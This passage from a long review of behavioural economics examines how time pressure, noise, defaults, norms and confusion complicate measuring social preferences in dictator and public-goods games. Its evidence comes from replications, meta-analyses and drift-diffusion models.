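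Krajbich and colleagues found the same pattern in dictator games. Twenty-five people made 70 choices each. Generous choices took 3.1 seconds and selfish ones 2.8. But people chose selfishly 64 percent of the time, and those who did so most often were especially slow when they chose generously. Among people who chose each option about equally often, the difference in response time was close to zero. It also disappeared when the researchers compared choices with the same difference in utility, calculated from each person's own weights for being ahead and behind.

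This criticism applies to conclusions drawn from response times, not to dual-process theory itself. In a reply titled *Rethinking fast and slow*, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) define intuitive processes as those that a stimulus triggers automatically, and deliberative processes as those that depend on working memory. On this definition, speed is only a typical sign of intuition. A better test is to limit people's opportunity to deliberate and see whether their choices change.

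### The missed deadlines

Rand, Greene and Nowak had also run such tests. In one, students in groups of four received 4 dollars each and played a public-goods game in which every dollar contributed returned 50 cents to each member (m = 0.5). Some had to decide within 10 seconds and others had to wait at least 10 seconds. The hurried students contributed 15 percentage points more, but the researchers had excluded everyone who broke the time rule, including about half of those under time pressure.

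Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated this experiment in 21 laboratories in 12 countries, with 3,596 participants. They committed in advance to an analysis that included everyone, whether or not they had met the time limit. The table gives the extra contribution under time pressure in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals where available:

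| People included | 2012 study | 2017 replication |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.6 (−1.8 to 19.0) | −0.4 (−2.6 to 1.9) |
| Only those who obeyed the time limits | 15.3 | 10.4 (6.2 to 14.4) |

In the replication, 66 percent of people under time pressure missed the deadline, whereas 7.5 percent of those told to wait answered too early. Excluding these people can create a difference in contributions even if time pressure affects nobody. Suppose a third of people decide quickly and contribute 70 percent, while the rest decide slowly and contribute 55 percent, for an average of 60 percent. If researchers keep only the quick people in the time-pressure group but nearly everyone in the waiting group, time pressure appears to raise contributions by about 10 percentage points.

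In 18 of the 21 laboratories in this experiment, people under time pressure contributed more than half of their money on average. By Krajbich and colleagues' reasoning, when contributing is the more popular option, the people who find it easy to contribute are also the quickest, so there was good reason to expect quick people to contribute more.

Rand (2017), in *Reflections on the Time Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report*, replied that the exclusions reveal a real effect. If time pressure works only on those who meet the deadline, including everyone dilutes the measured effect to about a third of its true size. The replication would then be consistent with a true effect of up to 5.5 points. This is correct, but by the same calculation time pressure could reduce contributions by up to 7.6 points, and 5.5 points is only about a third of the original estimate.

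Rand also suggested that the timer on the decision screen, a new feature of the replication, might have annoyed or confused people who ran out of time and made them contribute less. That would hide a positive effect on the others, but Rand acknowledged that this explanation came after the results. When Rand controlled for differences such as trust, experience and understanding of the game, the effect among those who obeyed remained at about 12 points. These controls account only for the differences that the researchers measured. How attractive each person found cooperation in this game would affect both speed and contributions, and is hard to measure separately. The analysis of everyone is therefore better evidence of whether time pressure causes cooperation.

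Time limits have other weaknesses. Capraro notes that people can deliberate while reading the instructions, before the clock starts, and that a limit of 5 to 10 seconds may leave enough time to think. Missed deadlines are easier to prevent. Some researchers let participants practise on other games first, and others charged them for every second they took.

### What the meta-analyses found

Researchers also limit deliberation by giving people digits to memorise while they decide, tiring them with a demanding task beforehand, or asking them to follow their feelings. Rand (2016), in *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, combined 67 studies that used these methods or time limits, with 17,647 participants. In games where contributing always costs the contributor money, promoting intuition raised cooperation by about 6 percentage points. The estimate fell to about 4 points when it included people who had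 not followed the instructions. For time pressure alone, Bouwmeester and colleagues give figures of 4.3 points without such people and 1.3 with them.

A newer meta-analysis, from 2020, covered 82 experiments and included all 29,315 participants. The average effect on cooperation was 2.2 points. Most of it came from six experiments that told people to rely on emotion instead of reason, which raised cooperation by about 15 points. Without those six, the effect was 1 point and not statistically significant. The estimate for time pressure was 0.6 points.

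The six experiments are hard to interpret. Capraro warns that when instructions mention intuition or reason, participants may choose what they think an intuitive or rational person should choose. Telling people to follow their emotions may also make them consider the other person's feelings, which would change their weights without reducing deliberation. The 2020 analysis found no larger effects in experiments where more people followed the instructions, which is evidence against Rand's view that missed deadlines hide a real effect. A true effect of 1 point is still possible, but a single experiment would need about 50,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting it.

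The results for giving don't support either theory any better. Another 2020 meta-analysis combined 60 experiments in which 12,574 people divided money with a passive recipient or a charity. Promoting intuition changed giving by −0.015 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.070 to 0.041. Giving fell significantly in 8 experiments, rose significantly in 5 and did not change significantly in the other 47. An earlier, smaller analysis had found that promoting intuition made women, but not men, more generous. The larger one did not confirm this difference.

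A later version of the 2019 review adds a meta-analysis and also covers behaviour such as honesty and punishment. In it, Capraro concludes that intuition favours self-preservation. People who rely on intuition avoid harm to themselves, avoid harming others and dislike having less than others. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, this dislike of having less would mean that alpha is higher when people do not deliberate. But hurried people may only be quicker to retaliate, and no more averse to inequality.

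The averages rule out a strong, universal intuition toward either generosity or selfishness, but time pressure could still have large effects that cancel out, making some people more generous and others more selfish.

### A biased starting point

A small change to the drift-diffusion model produces such opposite effects. In the basic version, the evidence starts midway between the generous barrier at h and the selfish barrier at −h. Time pressure moves the barriers closer together, because people settle for less evidence. This makes choices noisier and brings everyone's share of generous choices nearer to 50 percent, so generous people should become more selfish and selfish people more generous.

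Now suppose the evidence starts at s, which is positive if the person leans towards the generous option and negative if they lean towards the selfish one. As evidence accumulates, the average value of exp(−2d × evidence) stays constant, because over a time t the drift multiplies it by exp(−2d²t) and the noise multiplies it by exp(2d²t). Its starting value must therefore equal its average value at the barriers:

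exp(−2ds) = P × exp(−2dh) + (1 − P) × exp(2dh),

where P is the probability of a generous choice. Solving for P gives

P = [1 − exp(−2d × (h + s))] / [1 − exp(−4dh)].

In the choice between (400, 400) and (750, 375), a person with a sigma of 0.1 has a drift of d = 0.0875 towards the generous option. The table shows how often this person chooses it with three different starting points:

| Starting point | Ordinary barriers (h = 1) | Under time pressure (h = 0.5) |
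|---|---|---|
| 0.3 towards selfish | 39% | 21% |
| Neutral | 54% | 52% |
| 0.3 towards generous | 69% | 81% |

Time pressure enlarges both leanings because it lowers the barrier from 1 to 0.5, so a starting bias of 0.3 covers 60 percent of the distance to the barrier instead of 30 percent. This holds only if the bias stays the same size when the barriers move. If it shrank in proportion, to 0.15, the shares under time pressure would be 37 and 67 percent, and the deadline would have little effect.

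The people in all three rows have identical preferences. A researcher who ignored the starting point and kept the precision at 0.014 would infer from the choices under time pressure that sigma is −0.18 for the first person and 0.35 for the last. The first would appear averse to being behind, and the last would appear to have strong Charness-Rabin preferences.

A biased starting point also affects response times. If the process starts at 0.3, with the selfish barrier at 1 and the generous barrier at −1, generous choices take about 50 percent longer than selfish ones, even when the two options are the same. Krajbich and colleagues found no such difference after controlling for utility, but they averaged across people, so opposite biases could have cancelled out.

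Chen and Krajbich (2018), in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, studied these effects in 102 people who each made 200 choices as dictators. The dictator always had more than the other person and could give up 2 to 10 units to bring the other person 3 to 57. In one choice, for example, the dictator could go from 95 units to 85 to raise the other person's payoff from 18 to 21. People had no time limit in 100 of the choices, had to answer within 2 seconds in 50, and had to wait 10 seconds before answering in the other 50.

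Chen and Krajbich estimated each person's beta separately for each condition. People with a high beta when they had unlimited time became more generous under time pressure, and people with a low beta became more selfish. With a forced delay, selfish people became more generous and generous people became less so, though the second change was not statistically significant. Under time pressure, 46 people were more generous than after a delay and 56 were more selfish. The 46 included 43 percent of the women and 48 percent of the men, so there was again no sign that intuition makes women in particular more generous.

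They then estimated starting points from the choices without a time limit. People who became more selfish under time pressure started about 9 percent of the way from the midpoint to the selfish barrier, and people who became more generous started about 19 percent of the way to the generous barrier. These biases are smaller than the 30 percent in the example, but they are persuasive evidence because the researchers estimated them from different choices from the ones that showed the effect of time pressure. The model with a biased start fitted 71 of the 102 people better than the model without one. It also predicted new choices somewhat better overall, though a plain logit model did slightly better for the group that leaned towards selfishness.

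Under time pressure, 26 people had an estimated beta below −1 or above 2, so the individual estimates are very rough. The dictators were also always ahead, and beta and rho coincide in that position, so the experiment cannot show whether people in a hurry care more about equality or about efficiency.

The response times are evidence against a default response that ignores payoffs. Even with only 2 seconds to choose, people decided faster when the options differed more in utility, so they were still comparing them.

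### What people look at first

Chen and Krajbich suggest that people first scan their own payoffs, which tells them which option is selfish. This could explain how they can lean towards the generous option from the start. A bias in the starting point may therefore partly reflect what people look at first.

In *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice*, Teoh and colleagues (2020) tracked participants' eye movements as they chose between generous and selfish options. Under high time pressure, participants took 0.86 seconds on average, compared with 3.71 seconds under low pressure, and looked early at their own payoffs. The share of generous choices fell from 41.1 to 36.5 percent, but this drop did not recur in either of two replications. What participants looked at first helped explain whose generosity changed.

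The choice between (400, 400) and (750, 375) shows how this could work. For a decider with a sigma of 0.1, choosing the generous option lowers utility by 22.5 through their own payoff and raises it by 35 through the other person's, a net gain of 12.5. At a precision of 0.014, a decider who considers both people's payoffs chooses the generous option 54 percent of the time. With the same weights, this falls to 42 percent if they run out of time after reading only their own payoffs, and rises to 62 percent if they have read only the other person's.

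*The Games We Play* (Teoh and Hutcherson, 2022) found that time pressure made people prioritise information about their own payoffs in dictator games but about the other person's payoffs in ultimatum games, where a proposer earns nothing unless the responder accepts. People in a hurry also chose more often without having looked at both. The same deadline may therefore reduce generosity in one game and increase it in another, which could explain some of the conflicting results. The study did not test whether changing what people look at changes their choices, but an experimenter could do so by showing the other person's payoffs first. If people in a hurry then became more generous, the order in which they read the payoffs would explain part of an apparently selfish intuition.

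## How much baseline giving is preference

A dictator who cares only about money can still look generous by making errors. Suppose such a dictator divides $10 in whole dollars and chooses by the logit rule, with a choice precision of 0.5 per dollar. Each gift is then 61 percent as likely as the gift one dollar smaller. The dictator gives nothing 40 percent of the time and gives $1.50 on average. Because this dictator does best by giving nothing, every error is a positive gift that looks like kindness.

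Real dictators give about 20 percent on average, and about a third give nothing. Noise alone comes fairly close to matching these figures. But about a fifth of real dictators split the money equally, while the noisy selfish dictator does so 3 percent of the time, so noise does not explain equal splits.

The amount of giving that noise can explain depends on the precision. Charness and Rabin's estimate for the model with rho and sigma is 0.014 per unit, or 1.4 per dollar at the Berkeley exchange rate. A selfish dictator with that precision gives only 33 cents. Their estimate for pure self-interest is 0.004, or 0.4 per dollar, and a selfish dictator with that precision gives $1.90, nearly all of the usual gift. Both estimates come from the same choices, so a researcher who assumes selfishness will find much more noise, and can attribute more of the giving to it, than one who allows for social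 preferences.

### Choices that separate error from kindness

An experimenter can keep the cost of helping fixed and vary how much the other person gains. At a precision of 0.5, a selfish person pays $1 to help 38 percent of the time, whether the other person gains $1 or $4. Someone who is ahead and has a rho of 0.4 helps 48 percent of the time when the gain is $1 and 62 percent when it is $4.

It also helps to include choices in which an error would harm the other person. If paying $1 took $4 from someone, the selfish person would do that 38 percent of the time too, but the person with a rho of 0.4 would do it only 25 percent of the time. Let H be the logarithm of the odds of paying to help, and D the logarithm of the odds of paying to do equal damage. If x is the amount the other person gains or loses per dollar paid, then

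rho / (1 − rho) = (H − D) / (−x × (H + D)).

Here H is 0.5, D is −1.1 and x is 4. The right side is therefore 1.6/2.4, or two thirds, which gives a rho of 0.4. Precision cancels out of the formula, so noise is no longer mistaken for kindness.

Errors can also cancel out if the selfish choice is in the middle of the range. Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, notes that such experiments usually come much closer to the selfish prediction than public-goods games do. But noise can then hide kindness, as in one of Andreoni's earlier experiments, where contributions in two conditions differed as altruism predicts, although neither differed significantly from the selfish prediction.

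### Options to take

Taking games let the dictator take money from the other person as well as give it. In an experiment by List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, both people had $5 and the dictator had a further $5 to share. In one version the dictator could only give, in another the dictator could also take $1, and in a third the dictator could take up to $5. A fourth version had the same options as the third, but both people had earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour. The table compares the results with a selfish dictator who has a precision of 0.5 and chooses in 50-cent steps:

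| Options | Dictators | Gave something | Noisy selfish dictator | Average gift | Noisy selfish dictator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | 76% | $1.33 | $1.38 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | 55% | $0.33 | $0.72 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | 6% | −$2.48 | −$3.29 |
| Give or take up to $5, earned money | 47 | 6% | 6% | −$1.00 | −$3.29 |

The model of a selfish dictator who makes random errors fits the first version almost exactly and correctly predicts the direction of the change in the next two. List stresses that many dictators who could take money took less than the maximum, but random errors would also produce this result. When dictators can take up to $5, the most selfish choice moves from giving nothing to taking $5, and errors can still only be in the recipient's favor.

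The results from the fourth version, which used earned money, rule out this explanation. In that version, 66 percent of dictators neither gave nor took, whereas the noisy selfish dictator would do so 2 percent of the time. Only 13 of the 47 took anything. The possible payoffs were the same as in the third version, so a fixed utility function that depends only on payoffs predicts the same behaviour in both, whatever its weights.

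The option to take a single dollar is also a problem for the Fehr-Schmidt, Bolton-Ockenfels and Charness-Rabin models. In all three, a dictator's utility rises up to the best gift and falls beyond it, so anyone who prefers giving $2 to giving nothing must also prefer giving nothing to taking $1. That person should still give $2 when taking is possible, yet the share of givers fell by half. A more unusual utility function could let some givers switch to taking the dollar, but not to giving nothing and taking nothing. List's averages imply that about 10 of the 46 dictators took the dollar, which leaves 20 (43 percent) who neither gave nor took, compared with 29 percent when taking was impossible. That increase could be due to chance in groups of this size, but the fall in giving is statistically significant.

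List extended an experiment by Bardsley, published in 2008, in which dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two. Bardsley also found that people were less willing to give when they could take.

List's explanation is that people infer from the options which norm applies. An experimenter who hands the dictator money and asks whether they would like to share it seems to expect a gift, and giving nothing is the most selfish option. If the dictator can also take money from the other player, giving nothing becomes a moderate choice. On this reading, many dictators in the ordinary game give to avoid looking selfish, to themselves or to others.

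One reply is that norms and social preferences are compatible explanations. List accepts that the results are evidence of social preferences, though not of the kind in the Fehr-Schmidt and Bolton-Ockenfels models. People may dislike taking money from others more than they enjoy giving it, in which case their utility depends on what they did as well as on how the money is finally divided. The norm-based reading, like Binmore and Shaked's appeal to norms, can fit any result unless researchers measure the norm separately, for example by asking people how appropriate each choice would be.

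### Contributing to computers

In a public-goods game, a member earns the most by contributing nothing, so people who misunderstand the game can only contribute too much. Andreoni tried to measure the effect of this confusion with three sets of 40 economics students, who played ten rounds in randomly changing groups of five with an m of 0.5. The first set played the ordinary game. The second were paid according to how their earnings ranked within their group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. The third saw their ranks but received their ordinary earnings.

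Payment by rank removes the gain from cooperation, because the group's total payment is fixed and contributing lowers the contributor's rank. Inequity aversion is unlikely to sustain contributions either. If all five members contribute equally, each gets 80 cents. A member who contributes less gets 95 cents and leaves the others with 76.25 on average. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, contributing less is worthwhile unless beta is above 0.8. Andreoni therefore attributed contributions under this rule to confusion.

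On average, 72 percent of students contributed something in the ordinary game, 57 percent when they saw their ranks and 26 percent when their rank determined their payment. Andreoni attributed the difference between the last two figures to kindness. The difference between the first two could reflect either kindness or confusion, because information about ranks might make people more competitive or clear up confusion. Kindness therefore accounts for between 43 and 67 percent of cooperation, and confusion for the rest. Confusion explained 81 percent of cooperation in the first round but 14 percent in the last.

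Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, used a simpler method. They had 20 people play in groups of four and 32 others each play with three computers. The second group knew their partners were computers and saw before each decision how much the computers would contribute. People gave 52.8 percent of their tokens to the pot when playing with other people and 28.6 percent with computers. Houser and Kurzban concluded that 54 percent of contributions in the ordinary game came from confusion.

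That figure could be too low, because seeing the computers' contributions in advance may have made the game easier to understand. It could also be too high, because some people may have wanted to save the experimenter money or avoid looking greedy, and neither motive is a misunderstanding.

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, extended the criticism to conditional cooperators, people who contribute more when others do. They are important evidence for inequity aversion because matching others' contributions keeps payoffs equal. But participants divided into the same types when they played with computers, and those who misunderstood the game cooperated more. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* reports that about half of participants were conditional cooperators when playing with computers, close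 to the share when playing with people.

Confusion may also explain why contributions fall over time. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), who favour self-interested learning over fairness as the explanation, tested this by showing some people only their own earnings and others only what their group members had contributed. Contributions fell 1.7 percentage points per round faster among people who saw only their earnings. If the fall came from conditional cooperators' disappointment in others, it should have been faster among those who saw contributions. This is good evidence that some people were learning how the game worked, though it does not show why the others contributed.

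Wang, Li and colleagues replied in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (2024) with two experiments in which participants had to pass a longer quiz before playing. By their measure, at most 4 percent still misunderstood which contribution would earn them the most. People contributed more when playing with humans than with computers, and the mix of types also differed. They suggest that those who still contributed to computers were mainly following social norms.

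Two letters disputed this conclusion. *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that 74 percent of participants in the second experiment still gave the wrong answer when asked the 2016 question of whether a player's most profitable contribution depends on what others contribute. *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* (Fosgaard and Wengström, 2024) objected that without a comparison group given the usual instructions, the experiments could not show that the extra training had removed confusion. It also noted that some people misunderstand which choice is best for the group, and that the amount of confusion changes with the wording of the game.

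The two comprehension questions probably measure different things. Someone who knows that contributing nothing pays best when the others contribute 30 may still, with fairness in mind, say that the best contribution depends on the others. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, avoided this problem by telling some participants which strategies maximise their own income and the group's. This had no significant effect on contributions. If half of all contributions came from people who did not know how to earn the most, telling them should have made a clear difference.

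These results are consistent if some contributions to computers are not mistakes. A person who habitually matches others, or who thinks that contributing is what one does in such a situation, may also contribute when playing with a computer, even after learning that contributing does not pay. The comparison with computers therefore measures how much people contribute without any concern for other players' payoffs, and confusion is only one possible reason for those contributions.

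### Imprecise perceptions of payoffs

The logit rule assumes that people know the payoffs and sometimes choose the wrong option. *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise* sets out the cognitive noise hypothesis, which holds that the brain represents the payoffs themselves imprecisely and compensates by relying partly on prior expectations, so judgements move towards a default. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive uncertainty*, describe a similar effect in decisions about risk, where people treat different problems as more alike than they are.

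Suppose someone can take an amount of money or let another person have a larger amount, and takes it if it is more than half of what the other would get. The perceived ratio of the two amounts is

perceived ratio = (true ratio)^a × (default ratio)^(1 − a),

where a is the weight on the actual numbers. With an a of 0.7 and a default ratio of 0.2, a choice between $6 for oneself and $10 for the other feels like a ratio of 0.43, so this person gives although they would prefer to take. With a default ratio of 1, a choice between $4 and $10 feels like a ratio of 0.53, so they take although they would prefer to give. Unlike logit noise, a default can move the point at which a person is indifferent, and a researcher would mistake the shift for a different preference.

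*Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* tested this with 300 students, who each made 240 choices of this kind. Half of them saw each amount as a sum to work out, such as 3.52 + 1.14. These students responded less to changes in the amounts, as expected if the sums added noise. They were also slightly more generous, choosing the money for themselves 42.9 percent of the time, compared with 45.2 percent for the other half. In the simple version, the average student was indifferent between 47.4 cents for themselves and a dollar for the other person. With sums, the figure was 52.8 cents, so the harder calculation made a dollar for someone else appear to be worth about 5 cents more.

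The same students then judged whether one number was larger than half of another, using the same pairs of numbers. Students who had to work out sums made more mistakes, and again chose the number that had stood for their own payment less often (35.1 percent compared with 38.8 percent). This task did not involve generosity, so the shift in giving probably came at least partly from how people perceive numbers.

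The mechanism is less certain. The paper attributes both shifts to a default in which one's own amount is smaller than the other person's, but the giving choices could not establish this without the number task. The estimated default ratio in that task was about one half, which is also the ratio that separates right from wrong answers. A pull towards that ratio moves a judgement closer to the dividing line but never across it, so in the paper's model the default could not have changed which number people chose.

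Some of the choices also measure error. When students chose between nothing for themselves and a positive amount for the other person, 1.0 percent chose nothing in the simple version and 3.2 percent did in the version with sums. Choosing nothing left the other person worse off and helped nobody. Such errors are far too rare to explain most giving, though people make more errors when options are closer in value.

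The effect may not be confined to this task. The same paper cites Bao and Pei (2024), who found that people who were less certain of their decisions contributed more to a public good. Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, found that noise varies with the costs and benefits of effort. Their data are not about giving, but the result is a reason not to assume that an error rate measured in one game applies to another.

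### Dividing up the giving

A model of observed giving needs at least four parts, which are preference, error, default responses and norms. The earlier formula for default responses, where q is the probability of following the default, can be extended to norms. If n is the probability that a person follows a norm, then

P(helping) = n × norm + q × default + (1 − n − q) × P(helping when choosing by utility).

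Like the default, the norm is 1 if it favours helping and 0 if it does not. Preference and error are both in the last term, as the utility weights and the choice precision. Each part requires different data:

| Part | Data that identify it |
|---|---|
| Weights on others' payoffs | Choices with the same cost but different gains and losses for others, both when ahead and when behind |
| Error | Repeated choices, and choices in which one option is worse for everyone |
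| Default response | Choices under time pressure that do not respond to payoffs |
| Norm | Changes in wording, options to take or the source of the money that leave payoffs the same, and separate ratings of what is appropriate |

No experiment discussed here includes all of these, so any overall division is rough. In Houser and Kurzban's experiment, 46 percent of contributions depended on the other players being human. This is probably close to an upper limit for preferences over payoffs in that game, because it also includes norms that people apply only to other people. The other 54 percent combines error, defaults and norms that people apply even to computers. List's results show that norms matter a great deal in the dictator game, but they do not give a percentage, because people who follow a norm may also care about the recipient.

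Even with perfect data, the share of giving due to preference depends on whether one imagines removing the preference or removing the noise. The person with a rho of 0.4 pays $1 to give someone $4 in 62 percent of cases, while a selfish person with the same precision does so in 38 percent. Removing the preference would eliminate only 24 of the 62 points, which suggests that most of the helping is error. But removing the noise would raise helping to 100 percent, because this person always prefers to help, so none of the helping is a mistake.

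The choice of utility function can change the answer even more. Of Charness and Rabin's 80 dictators, 49 percent chose (750, 375) over (400, 400). The earlier predictions were 5 percent for an alpha of 0.5 and 54 percent for a sigma of 0.1. If everyone had that alpha, about 46 percent of people would have to be following a norm or a default in favour of helping, whereas nobody would have to be if everyone had that sigma. The same choices can therefore count as habit or error under an equity model and as preference under an efficiency model. This dependence on the utility function also weakens Hutcherson and colleagues' error estimate.

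The opposite happens when people refuse to let someone else get ahead. In Berkeley, 31 percent chose (400, 400) over (750, 400), which a Fehr-Schmidt decider does by preference. A Charness-Rabin decider with a sigma of 0.1 would make this choice by mistake 38 percent of the time, so under that model all of these choices could be errors.

Public-goods games have the same problem, and solving it requires data on beliefs. With four members and an m of 0.5, a Charness-Rabin member who cares only about the total contributes if lambda is above one third, whatever the others do. A Fehr-Schmidt member contributes only if beta is above 0.5 and enough of the others contribute too. Someone who contributes while expecting the others not to is acting on a preference in the Charness-Rabin model but making a mistake in the Fehr-Schmidt model. An experimenter who has not asked people what they expected cannot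 tell how many contributors did this.
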